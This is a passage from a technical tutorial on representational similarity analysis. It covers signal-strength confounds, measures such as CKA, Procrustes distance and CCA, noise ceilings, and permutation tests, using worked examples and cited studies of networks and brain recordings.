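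If *T*/*n* = 1, a pattern of length 3 has a reliability of 0.9, and a pattern of length 0.65 has a reliability of 0.3. Collecting more inputs for the weak condition raises its reliability slowly. The ratio *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) is proportional to *n*, so raising *ρ* from 0.3 to 0.9, which raises the ratio from 3/7 to 9, takes 21 times as many inputs, for example 1,050 sentences instead of 50.

Attenuation can also create false agreement between networks. Suppose the true cosine is 0.5 for every pair of four conditions in both networks, so all true distances are equal. If the same condition is unreliable in both networks, the expected RDMs correlate perfectly. If the unreliable condition is the first in one network and the last in the other, they correlate at −0.33, just as they did with unequal strength.

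Reliability depends on the baseline from which patterns are measured. If every pattern contains a shared component of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 1 specific to that pattern, and *T*/*n* is 1, the reliability measured from zero is 101/102, or 0.99. Subtracting the shared component lowers it to 0.5. High agreement between repeated measurements of the raw patterns therefore doesn't show that the differences between concepts were measured reliably.

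*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) derives a similar result for a whole comparison. When one system's distances include random residuals with variance *σ*², CKA is multiplied by 1/√(1 + *σ*²/*ς*²), where *ς*² is the variance of the distances without the residuals. If the two variances are equal, the factor is 0.71. This factor lowers the overall score, whereas weakening individual conditions can also change which pairs appear closest.

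### Likely causes in networks

Word frequency is one likely cause of unequal signal strength. Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023) took almost a million words and averaged each word's BERT activations over its occurrences in a collection of books (*Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*). The length of a word's average activation vector correlated at 0.38 with the logarithm of its frequency. For very common function words such as "the" and "of", the correlation was only 0.17.

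A correlation of 0.38 means frequency accounts for about 14% of the variance in length. The study measured length from zero, so the lengths also include any component that all words share. It tested only English words and only BERT's last layer, so the relation may be stronger or weaker in current models.

Frequency also affects cosines between individual occurrences of a word. Zhou and colleagues used pairs of sentences containing the same word and counted the word as having the same meaning in both when the cosine was above a threshold. Among the most frequent words, this method judged 25% of pairs to have the same meaning, while people judged 54% to. The wider scatter of frequent words is a more plausible explanation than the length of their patterns. Wider scatter makes a single occurrence a less reliable estimate of the word's average pattern, so the cosine between two occurrences falls.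 Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues blame length because it appears in the denominator of the cosine, but lengthening a pattern without changing its direction increases the numerator by the same factor, so length alone can't lower a cosine.

Frequent words therefore seem to have both longer average patterns and more noise. Whether their averages are more or less reliable than those of rare words depends on whether the difference in length or the difference in noise is larger.

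The number of tokens in a word could matter too. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one such as "pangolin" may be split into several. If a researcher averages *k* token patterns that each have length *L*, and the cosine between any two of them is *c*, the average has length

*L*√(1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*c*).

With four tokens, the average is 0.79 times as long as a single token's pattern if *c* = 0.5, and half as long if *c* = 0. These values are calculated assuming that all token patterns have equal lengths and equal cosines, which needn't be true in a real model.

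Passages that barely evoke a concept weaken its pattern in a similar way. Suppose 60 of 100 passages evoke a concept fully, and the other 40 leave the activations at the baseline. The average pattern then has 60% of its intended length and 36% of its intended squared length. Mixing the two kinds of passage also adds scatter, equal to 24% of the full pattern's squared length for each input. The shorter pattern and the added scatter both reduce reliability.

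### Testing the remedies

Balancing the samples is an easy way to equalize the bias from noise. If every condition in the example of unequal noise had only 4 inputs, all three expected distances would be 3 and the false order would disappear, but discarding the other inputs would make the estimates noisier. When scatter differs between conditions, sample sizes proportional to *T* give equal bias. Neither approach equalizes the strength of the true patterns. Cross-validation corrects for unequal noise without discarding data, so balancing is mainly useful for keeping the precision of the estimates similar.

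The two four-condition networks that pair their conditions differently provide a simple test of remedies for unequal signal strength. Their cosine distances correlate at −0.50, so a successful remedy should remove the apparent agreement between them.

| Comparison of the two networks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distances, plain or cross-validated | 0.93 |
| Ranks of those distances | 0.73 |
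| Cosine distances | −0.50 |
| Cosine distances after subtracting the mean of the four patterns | 0.77 |
| Squared Euclidean distances, controlling for strength | −0.50 |

Length normalization works here if the researcher measures patterns from the right baseline. Subtracting the mean of the four patterns brings back most of the false agreement, because the strong condition pulls the mean toward itself. The weak patterns then all point partly away from the strong one, so their cosine distances from it are large in both networks. Leaving the mean in doesn't solve the problem in an anisotropic layer, because cosine distances still depend on signal strength. A fixed mean from a separate sample avoids both problems, as long as a few strong inputs don't dominate that sample.

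Attenuation also remains after normalization, but a researcher can try to reverse it by dividing each observed cosine by √(*ρ*ₓ*ρ*ᵧ). To estimate a pattern's reliability *ρ*, the researcher can split its inputs in half, average the activations in each half, and take the cosine *r* between the two averages, measured from the same baseline. The reliability of the average over all the inputs is then about 2*r*/(1 + *r*). In the earlier example, dividing the observed cosine of 0.42 by √(0.9 × 0.3) gives about 0.8, the true value.

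When patterns are weak, small errors in the reliability estimate can change the corrected cosine a lot. If the researcher had estimated the lower reliability as 0.2 instead of 0.3, the corrected cosine would have been 0.98, and an estimate of 0.1 would have given 1.39, which is impossible. Cross-validated correlation distances are unstable for the same reason. A safer approach is to set a minimum reliability before seeing the results, drop any condition that falls below it in either system, and list the dropped conditions with the results.

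Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues tried a different correction, which raises the cosines of frequent words by an amount that depends on their frequency. The corrected cosines identified 84% of the pairs that people had judged to have the same meaning, up from 75%, but the share of "same" answers that were right fell from 64% to 61%. They chose the size of the correction to fit human judgments, so applying it before comparing BERT with people would adjust the model toward people before the comparison began.

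One can keep the Euclidean distances and use a strength-only control RDM to test how much of the agreement strength could explain. Its entry for each pair of conditions is the sum of their squared strengths, which is the squared distance their patterns would have if they were perpendicular. To keep noise from inflating these values, one can estimate each squared strength as the inner product of the condition's patterns from two data partitions, after subtracting the baseline from both. A partial correlation then measures how much the two networks' RDMs still agree after controlling for strength. If the networks have different strengths, the analysis needs a control RDM for each.

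In the example, this lowers the correlation from 0.93 to −0.50. The control can also reveal agreement that differences in signal strength had hidden. In a comparison with people, correlating the network's control RDM with the human RDM shows how high the score could be based on signal strength alone, without any information about direction.

The control corrects only part of the distortion, because strength also multiplies the effect of direction. A cosine of 0.4 reduces the squared distance by 0.8 between two weak conditions but by 2.4 between a weak condition and the strong one. After the control, the three pairs that include the strong condition still account for 90% of the remaining variance. The control can also remove real agreement if a concept's strength is related to its meaning.

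Simulation can show how these effects combine in a particular dataset. Schütt and colleagues used simulated data from deep networks to check their statistical tests, because they then knew which model was correct. A researcher comparing two networks could do something similar with fixed directions:

1. Estimate the direction and strength of every condition in each network.
2. Keep the directions, set all strengths to the same value, and correlate the two RDMs.
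3. Restore the original strengths, replace the directions with random ones, and correlate the RDMs again.
4. Repeat both simulations many times with noise at the level measured for each condition.

In the four-condition example, without noise, making the strengths equal gives a correlation of −0.50. Keeping the original strengths but using random perpendicular directions gives a correlation of 1, so strength alone can account for the high score. Real data would seldom be this clear, because the estimated direction of a weak condition is mostly noise, and the simulation would treat that noise as part of the true geometry.

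### When strength is part of the representation

A network sometimes represents information through differences in signal strength. A layer might encode "warm" and "hot" as patterns with the same direction but different lengths, and scaling both to length 1 would erase the distinction. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte therefore keep the overall level of activity in their analyses, arguing that a neuron reading the pattern could use any difference between conditions.

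Later layers of a network can also use differences in strength. Many language models first rescale each token's activation vector to a standard size, but they rescale the whole vector, including the part that all tokens share. A longer concept-specific part therefore still makes up a larger share of the rescaled vector.

To check whether a concept's strength persists across inputs, a researcher can measure it in new sentences, templates and sources. If "wolf" is strong only in sentences from an encyclopedia, its strength probably comes from the sample, and the researcher should remove the extra strength or collect better sentences. Strength that recurs in every sample is a property of the network, but it may still have little to do with meaning, because a word that was frequent in training could produce a longer activation vector in every template.

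Whether to control for stable differences in signal strength depends on the claim. If the claim is that two networks have the same activation geometry, these differences count, whatever their cause. But agreement that comes from word frequency is a confound if the claim is that the networks relate concepts by meaning in the same way, so the comparison should control for it. Comparisons with people need the same control, since someone rating how different a dog is from a wolf has no obvious reason to give a higher rating because one word is more common.

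A consistently strong signal also doesn't show that a feature matters to what the network does. *Representation Biases* describes networks in which features with similar computational roles take up very unequal shares of the variance. The blue and white backgrounds consistently influenced the networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied. But when the researchers changed the training to prevent a single direction from dominating, the block of similar layers disappeared and the networks generalized to new pictures just as well.

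## Comparing two distance matrices

Researchers compare two systems by scoring how well their RDMs over the same conditions agree. The simplest scores compare the distances on one side of the diagonal in one RDM with the corresponding distances in the other. CKA and Procrustes distance start from the activation patterns instead, although CKA is a form of RSA.

### Cosine, Pearson and Spearman

Let *d* and *m* be the two lists of distances. Their cosine similarity is

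*d* · *m* / (‖*d*‖ ‖*m*‖).

Pearson correlation is the same formula after subtracting each list's mean, and Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Doubling every distance in one system changes none of the three. Other changes of scale affect them differently, as the dog, cat, car and truck networks show:

| Score | Distances | Squared distances | Squared distances plus 10 |
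|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Pearson | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Spearman | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Squaring the distances stretches the long ones relative to the short ones but keeps their order, so only the Spearman correlation stays the same. Equal noise in all conditions would add a constant to every squared distance, which changes only the cosine similarity.

Pearson correlation therefore suits plain distances, as long as noise adds the same amount to each. Cosine similarity suits cross-validated distances, where zero means that two true patterns are identical. Pearson correlation ignores that zero point, and Diedrichsen and colleagues show that this can make different models indistinguishable. Suppose two models sort the conditions into the same categories, with distances of 1 within categories, but the distance between categories is 2 in the first model and 3 in the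 second. The Pearson correlation between these models is exactly 1, so both correlate equally well with any dataset. In a simulation of this kind, Pearson correlation identified the right model only half the time, while cosine similarity could tell the models apart.

In another simulation, neighboring conditions had correlated noise. Pearson correlation on plain distances picked the right model 65.1% of the time, regardless of how many partitions the data had. The cosine of cross-validated distances was less accurate than Pearson correlation with two partitions, but more accurate with more than two. When the noise was independent, Pearson correlation was always more accurate, though its lead shrank as the number of partitions grew.

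If a model predicts only the order of the distances, a rank correlation is appropriate. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend Kendall's τ_A when any model predicts ties. τ_A is the number of pairs of distances that the two RDMs put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

The choice between Pearson and Spearman can matter very little. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured how well brain activity during scene perception aligned across people and with models. Across brain regions, the alignment strengths computed with Pearson correlated at 0.99 with those computed with Spearman.

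### Distances that share a condition

An RDM of 50 conditions has 1,225 distances, but they all come from 50 patterns. If the estimate of the dog pattern is inaccurate, the error affects all 49 distances from dog.

Suppose every condition has independent noise of variance *v* in each unit. The dog–cat and dog–car differences then each have noise variance 2*v*. Both contain dog's noise, so their covariance is *v* and their correlation is 0.5. Squared distances square these differences. When the true distances are zero, this also squares the correlation, so the errors of two distances that share a condition correlate at 0.25. Distances with no condition in common, such as dog–cat and car–truck, have uncorrelated errors.

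Together, these small correlations make the noise much larger in some directions than in others. With 50 conditions, according to the covariance formula of Diedrichsen and colleagues, the noise variance is 50 times as large in the direction in which all distances grow together as in most other directions. It is 25 times as large as in most directions in another 49, where some conditions move away from all the others. An ordinary cosine gives the noisiest directions as much weight as the most precise ones.

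Diedrichsen and colleagues correct this by applying noise whitening to the distances. Their whitened cosine is

*d*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*m* / √(*d*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*d* · *m*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*m*).

The matrix *V* holds the correlations between the errors in the distances. In the simplest case, it has 1 on the diagonal, 0.25 for pairs of distances that share a condition and 0 elsewhere. Longer distances have larger errors, but simulations suggest that accounting for this would improve the results only slightly.

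In earlier simulations by the same group, methods that ignored these correlations chose the correct model 3–12% less often than a likelihood-ratio test, which is the best possible method when signal and noise are Gaussian. Diedrichsen and colleagues then simulated data based on three fMRI experiments, two on finger movements and one on pictures of objects. Whitening substantially improved the choice of model, often bringing it close to the optimum, and helped more as the number of conditions rose from 5 to 40. They report that whitening never makes the choice worse, though it makes no difference when the competing models differ only along directions with equal noise.

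Whitening also reduces the weight of changes that move one condition away from all the others, as a strong signal does. The reduction is too small to correct for unequal strength. For the two four-condition networks that share a strong condition but pair the conditions differently, whitening lowers the cosine between squared distances only from 0.98 to 0.94.

Cosine scores are often close to 1 even for poor models, because true distances are never negative. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore suggest comparing each model with a null model that puts all conditions equally far apart.

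### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare networks. Let *X* and *Y* be the two systems' tables of patterns, with a row for each condition and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. The tables *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ contain the inner products between conditions. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, which equals

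‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For networks A and B, linear CKA is 0.95.

Williams (2025) shows in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that linear CKA is the same as RSA with squared Euclidean distances if the RDMs are centered and then compared by cosine similarity. Centering subtracts from each entry of the full RDM the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the overall mean. A squared distance is *k*ᵢᵢ + *k*ⱼⱼ − 2*k*ᵢⱼ, where *k*ᵢⱼ is an inner product. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centering removes both and leaves −2 times the centered inner product. The factor of −2 cancels in the cosine similarity because it appears in both systems.

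Centering can change the score considerably. Suppose one network has a single unit with activations 1, −1 and 0 for three conditions, and another has 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first network and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. Their cosine similarity is 1/3, their Pearson correlation is −1 and their linear CKA is 0. Williams notes that for three points in two dimensions, the uncentered cosine can't go below 1/3. He leaves open whether researchers should always center.

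Diedrichsen and colleagues derived the same quantity in a different way. They showed that the whitened cosine of plain squared distances is identical to linear CKA if noise is equal and independent across conditions. So when a study reports different scores for CKA and RSA, the difference comes from a specific choice, such as using correlation distance, using ranks or not centering.

CKA can also use another kernel in place of the inner product, such as exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖²/ℓ). This kernel approaches zero as the distance grows, so all long distances are treated as about equal. Gröger and colleagues point out that a small ℓ emphasizes close neighbors. Kornblith and colleagues set ℓ in proportion to the square of the median distance and got results similar to those of linear CKA in most experiments.

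### Procrustes distance and canonical correlation

Procrustes distance looks for the rotation or reflection *R* that brings one table of patterns closest to the other. The squared distance is

min ‖*X* − *YR*‖² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. Researchers usually center the tables and scale each to length 1 first, so that the squared distance runs from 0 to 2. If one layer is narrower, they can add columns of zeros to its table.

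Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows much more flexible matching. It finds a weighted sum of units in each system such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across conditions. This gives the first canonical correlation,

*ρ*₁ = max corr(*Xw*, *Yu*),

where *w* and *u* are the weights. It then repeats the search for sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is usually the mean of these correlations or of their squares.

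| Measure | Score for A and B | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by uniform scaling | Unchanged by any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Squared Procrustes distance, after scaling | 0.09 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CCA gives a perfect score of 1 even though the networks have different geometries. After centering, a unit's values across the four conditions can vary in only three independent ways, and network B has three units. Each unit in network A therefore exactly equals a weighted sum of the units in B. Shuffling the condition labels in A would not change the score.

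Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many units as conditions. For a layer of 8,192 units, even 8,000 concepts would be too few for such a measure to distinguish between full-rank representations.

The argument for allowing such maps is that the next layer could adjust its weights to compensate, leaving the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that the map can still change how a network learns, because gradient descent makes progress first along the directions with the most variance. They also found that networks trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components. An invertible map can shrink those components and enlarge directions that barely vary. CCA gives the same result after such a map, so it discards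 this similarity between the networks.

When researchers cluster a large collection of networks, two networks that are both close to a third shouldn't be far from each other. Williams, Kunz and colleagues point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that the usual CCA, RSA and CKA scores don't guarantee this. Suppose three networks have one unit each, and their centered activations form vectors at 0°, 30° and 60°. CKA is the squared cosine of the angle between two vectors, so 1 − CKA is 0.25 for each neighboring pair but 0.75 for the outer pair, which is more than the two shorter distances combined. Procrustes distance never has this problem if it isn't squared, and converting a mean canonical correlation to an angle also fixes it.

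### Large and small components

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write CCA and CKA as sums over pairs of principal components, one from each system. CCA weights the squared overlap of each pair equally, whereas CKA multiplies it by the variances of both components. A few high-variance components can therefore determine the CKA score.

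Suppose the variances of a layer's 768 principal components are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Deleting all but the first ten components removes 59% of the total variance, but CKA between the original and reduced layers is 0.97. The Procrustes similarity between them, the sum of singular values after scaling, is 0.64.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found a similar pattern in BERT. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, until the change exceeded the usual distance between networks trained from different seeds. They trained a linear classifier on the remaining activations to tell positive from negative sentences. The classifier was 80% accurate when no components were deleted.

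| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to canonical correlations that explain more of the original activations. It was the most sensitive measure here, but it did badly when Ding and colleagues compared separately trained networks. By this measure, the seventh layers of two such networks were farther apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in the same network. CKA distinguished the matching layer from layers 4 and 10, and Procrustes distance distinguished layers once they were four or five apart.

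Ding and colleagues then tested whether each measure's distances tracked differences in what the networks could do. Procrustes distance performed consistently well on tests involving layer depth and deleted components, but no measure did significantly better than chance on one set of networks that differed in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Davari and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which a CKA score changed while the network's behavior didn't.

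A component's weight also depends on how many units represent it. Duplicating a unit adds no information but doubles its contribution to every squared distance. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that, for related reasons, networks can match exactly under a weaker definition of alignment without having high linear CKA.

In the scene-perception study, switching from RSA with Pearson correlation to CKA changed the results more than switching to Spearman correlation did. The regional results from CKA and Pearson-based RSA still correlated at 0.91, but CKA gave higher alignment in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a later visual area, and lower alignment in early visual areas. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* attributes this shift to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components.

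### Agreement with behavior

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks with similar activations also behave alike. They used 19 image networks and 20 datasets, including stylized pictures, silhouettes, faces and flowers. They trained a linear classifier on each network's activations, then compared the classifiers' predictions and errors. This gave a table of behavioral similarity between networks, which they correlated with the table of activation similarity from each measure.

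| Measure | Mean correlation with behavioral similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity measures how well a weighted sum of one network's units predicts each unit in the other. Bo and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because its mapping is so flexible that trained networks could score highly at predicting the activations of untrained ones.

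This version of RSA used correlation distances and Kendall's rank correlation, so the gap between CKA and RSA doesn't show that CKA is better in general. Some networks had random weights, and the measures that agreed best with behavior also best separated trained from untrained networks. Part of their agreement with behavior probably comes from how easy it is to tell those two groups apart. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that another way of reading behavior from the activations could give different results.

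All these measures use straight-line distances between activation patterns. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, argue that distances along the surface formed by the activations can matter more. Rolling up a sheet of paper changes the straight-line distances between points on it, but not those along the paper. Their alternative compares how strongly each network stretches small input changes in different directions. They report that it distinguished networks whose hidden layers learned new features from networks whose hidden layers barely changed in training, while common measures rated the two kinds as highly similar.

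### Too few conditions or units

With few conditions and many units, CKA can be high for unrelated networks. If two layers of *p* units have independent random patterns for *n* conditions, linear CKA averages about *p*/(*p* + *n*). For 50 conditions and 8,192 units, this is 0.99. Random patterns in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so all conditions are about equally far apart in both networks.

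Gröger and colleagues describe an unbiased version of CKA that removes this inflation, so a score near zero means no more agreement than expected by chance. Cross-validated distances don't remove the inflation, because the true patterns of 50 unrelated concepts would still be about equally far apart in both networks.

More flexible measures generally need more inputs. Williams and colleagues found that measures allowing any linear map needed more inputs to settle than measures allowing only rotations. Even a rotation-based distance between convolutional layers was still rising after they had used all 10,000 images in a standard test set.

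By contrast, recording too few units makes similar systems look less similar than they are. Suppose 200 conditions evoke equally strong, mutually perpendicular patterns in a large population of neurons. If each of 20 recorded channels is a random mixture of those neurons, linear CKA between the recording and the full population averages about 0.30, although both have the same underlying geometry.

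According to Kang and colleagues, this loss occurs because the estimated principal components mix with one another when few units are recorded. Small components are affected most, and this can reverse the ranking of two models. In one simulation with 200 conditions and 30 recorded units, the first model matched the brain on its three largest components, and the second matched it on the next three. According to CCA, the second model matched the full population better, but the first scored higher on the recorded units.

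Their correction assumes that the variances of the components follow a power law, estimates how much mixing the limited recording caused, and infers the overlaps in the full population. When the true similarity was 1, it gave estimates close to 1 from only about 20 units. They also applied it to 20 of 103 neurons recorded from monkey V2, an early visual area, and the corrected scores were higher than the raw ones for every model. The true scores are unknown, so this doesn't show that the corrected values are accurate. The method also assumes that averaging repeated trials has removed most of the measurement noise. Comparisons between artificial networks don't need the correction if researchers record every unit.

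### Choosing a measure

In the vowel study, RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked the speech representations much alike, so the choice of measure doesn't always matter. When it does, it depends on what the researcher wants to count as a difference:

| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Are the relative distances the same? | Whitened cosine of cross-validated distances | Compare the score with that of a null model |
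| Is only the order of the distances the same? | Spearman or Kendall correlation | Unequal noise can still change the order |
| Do the largest components match? | Linear CKA, in its unbiased version when conditions are few | A few strong conditions can dominate |
| Do smaller components match too? | Procrustes distance | Small components are harder to estimate |
| Can a linear map recover the same information? | CCA or linear prediction, tested on new conditions | Needs many more conditions than units |
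| Does each condition have the same close neighbors? | Overlap between sets of nearest neighbors | Says nothing about distances between distant groups |

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes a measure of nearest-neighbor overlap. For each condition, this measure divides the number of nearest neighbors the two systems share by the number that appear in either system's list, then averages the ratios over conditions.

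If two measures disagree, a researcher can often find out why by changing one choice at a time. For example, if CKA is high but Procrustes similarity is much lower, the researcher can delete the smaller components from both networks and repeat the comparison to see whether those components caused the gap.

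## Noise ceilings and statistical tests

A correlation of 0.4 between two RDMs can be a poor score or the best one possible, depending on how noisy the RDMs are. If they come from two trained networks processing the same fixed set of images, both RDMs are exact, so a perfect match would score 1 and 0.4 is low. If one RDM instead comes from a person's brain recordings, noise might limit the correlation between any two people's RDMs to 0.16. A model with exactly the right geometry would then correlate with each person's RDM at about √0.16 = 0.4, and no model could be expected to do better.

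The noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could be expected to reach, given the noise in the data. Researchers can't compute it directly because they don't know the true geometry, so they estimate a lower and an upper bound.

### The two bounds

Nili and colleagues obtain both bounds from the agreement between participants. For the lower bound, they correlate each participant's RDM with the mean RDM of all the other participants, then average the results. The mean of the others still contains some noise, so it correlates less well with the participant's RDM than the true RDM would.

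For the upper bound, researchers correlate each participant's RDM with the mean RDM of all participants, including that one. If they first standardize the RDMs (or rank the distances, for Spearman correlation), no other RDM has a higher average correlation with these participants' RDMs than the mean does, so no model can score higher. But this bound is too high because the mean contains each participant's own noise, so each RDM is partly correlated with itself.

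With *n* participants and no signal, the upper bound of the noise ceiling is still about 1/√*n*. Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, saw this in recordings from 61 people. Before a picture appeared, when the data could contain no response to it, the upper bound was 0.128, or 1/√61, and the lower bound was 0.

If all participants share one true geometry and have equal, independent noise, both bounds follow from the correlation *r* between two participants' RDMs. The upper bound is √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*), and the lower bound is *r*/√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1)). For *r* = 0.16, they close in on the true ceiling as the number of participants grows:

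| Participants | Lower bound | True ceiling | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

If the best model falls short of the ceiling, Nili and colleagues advise looking for a better model. If it reaches a ceiling far below 1, they advise collecting better data, since the model may still have faults that are undetectable in such noisy data.

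### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Tan and Deng analyzed electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from people who viewed and rated street scenes of Berlin. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They compared the brain's geometry for 55 scenes with 17 other descriptions of the same scenes, most of them from pre-trained image models. DINOv2 ViT-B, a model that learned from images without labels, matched best. Its RDM correlated at only 0.098 with the RDMs of individual participants, but this was 51% of the noise ceiling's lower bound of 0.193.

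The same model correlated at 0.390 with the mean RDM of all participants, because averaging had removed much of the noise. To estimate what the correlation would be without the remaining noise, Tan and Deng divided it by the square root of the mean RDM's reliability:

1. The split-half reliability, which is the correlation between mean RDMs from two halves of the data, was 0.578.
2. The formula used earlier for split patterns, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), raises the estimate to 0.732 for the full sample.
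3. The corrected correlation is 0.390/√0.732 = 0.456.

Squaring 0.456 gives 0.21, so the best model accounted for about a fifth of the reliable variance in the brain's geometry. The corrected correlation is somewhat lower than the 51% above because that percentage is based on the lower bound, which underestimates the ceiling.

This calculation treats the model's RDM as free of noise, which is correct for fixed images. If both RDMs come from samples of sentences, the divisor is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, an observed score of 0.4 with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 becomes 0.4/√0.4 = 0.63. The correction rescales the whole score, so it can't fix an RDM in which noise has attenuated weak conditions more than strong ones.

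As with single patterns, low reliability makes the correction unstable. Tan and Deng also tested whether the brain's geometry depended on the rating a person was about to give. They divided the similarity between geometries under different ratings by the reliabilities, so a ratio of 1 would mean no dependence. The ratio was 1.06 overall and 1.22 in a time window where reliability was only 0.084. They attribute ratios above 1 to an upward bias from dividing by noisy estimates, and acknowledge that this bias could hide an effect of similar size.

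A ceiling also reflects anything else the participants have in common. Everyone in this experiment saw the same half of the scenes in the same block of trials. Before Tan and Deng corrected for this, an RDM that recorded only each scene's block scored 78% of the ceiling's lower bound. Subtracting each block's mean pattern reduced that RDM's score to about zero and lowered the ceiling from 0.281 to 0.193.

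Agreement with people's ratings was a poor guide to agreement with the brain's geometry. The image model SigLIP SO400M predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.87 on scenes left out of the fitting, but its match to the brain's geometry reached only 21% of the noise ceiling, the lowest of any description computed from the images.

### When an estimate is only a lower bound

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, derived formulas for common ceiling estimates and checked them on simulated recordings and three fMRI and EEG datasets. They studied encoding models, which predict the response of each voxel or electrode, rather than RSA. They found that the meaning of an estimate depends on whether every trial contains the same signal, which is nearly true of repeated trials from one person but usually not of trials from different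 people.

| Estimate | Same signal in every trial | Signal differs between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the averaged response | Nearly unbiased with enough stimuli | Lower bound that improves with more trials |
| Each trial against the mean of the others | Lower bound | Lower bound, however many trials there are |
| Each trial against the mean of all trials | Upper bound if noise levels are similar | Not a safe upper bound |

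As an extreme case, suppose a voxel follows a film's brightness in one person and its loudness in another, and the film's brightness and loudness are unrelated. The two recordings don't correlate, so the estimated ceiling is zero. But an encoding model fitted separately to each person could predict both recordings.

In simulations where the signal differed between trials, the supposed upper bound fell below the true ceiling from about eight trials onward. Noise that is correlated between trials instead raises every estimate. When only a lower bound is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the raw score divided by the lower bound, capped at 1.

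Maier and colleagues note that RSA avoids the bias from individual differences because it makes one prediction for all participants. A single RDM can't match every participant when they differ from each other, so their differences do limit its score. The bias could return if researchers fitted a model's RDM to each participant separately.

### Permuting the condition labels

A permutation test checks whether a score could have arisen by chance, which a noise ceiling doesn't show. The test repeatedly shuffles the condition labels of one RDM, reordering its rows and columns together, and recomputes the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of labelings, including the original, that give a correlation at least as high as the original one. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* used such tests to compare image models with the visual cortex.

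The four concepts dog, cat, car and truck can be matched between networks A and B in only 24 ways. Five of these matchings give a Spearman correlation of 0.66 or more, so *p* = 5/24 = 0.21, and the agreement between the networks isn't significant. One wrong matching, which pairs network A's dog, cat, car and truck with network B's truck, car, dog and cat, gives a perfect correlation. The eight matchings that keep the two animals together and the two vehicles together all give correlations of at least 0.43, and the other 16 give negative correlations.

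Shuffling the six distances individually would be a mistake, because all the distances from one condition have to move together. Relabeling the four conditions could not produce most of the 720 arrangements that individual shuffling allows.

A significant result means only that the RDMs are related. Schütt and colleagues call this a low bar, since physically similar stimuli tend to be close together in almost any representation. The test also can't distinguish agreement in meaning from agreement in signal strength. If the same few conditions evoke strong patterns in both networks, shuffling breaks that match too, so the original score is higher than the shuffled scores.

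Label permutation also can't show that one model is better than another, because it simulates unrelated RDMs. Comparing models requires simulating two that are equally related to the data. With 12 or more participants, Nili and colleagues compute the difference between the models' scores for each participant and apply a signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences consistently favor one model. Another option is to randomly flip the sign of each participant's result many times, as *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* did with 10,000 permutations.

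### Generalizing to new participants and new conditions

A test across participants assesses whether a result would recur with new people who saw the same stimuli. Claims about vision or language usually extend to new stimuli too. In the urban-scene data, DINOv2 ViT-B beat the image model CLIP ViT-B/32 in a test across participants (*p* = 0.008) but not when Tan and Deng resampled the scenes (*p* = 0.13). DINOv2's advantage would therefore probably recur with new viewers but might not extend to new scenes.

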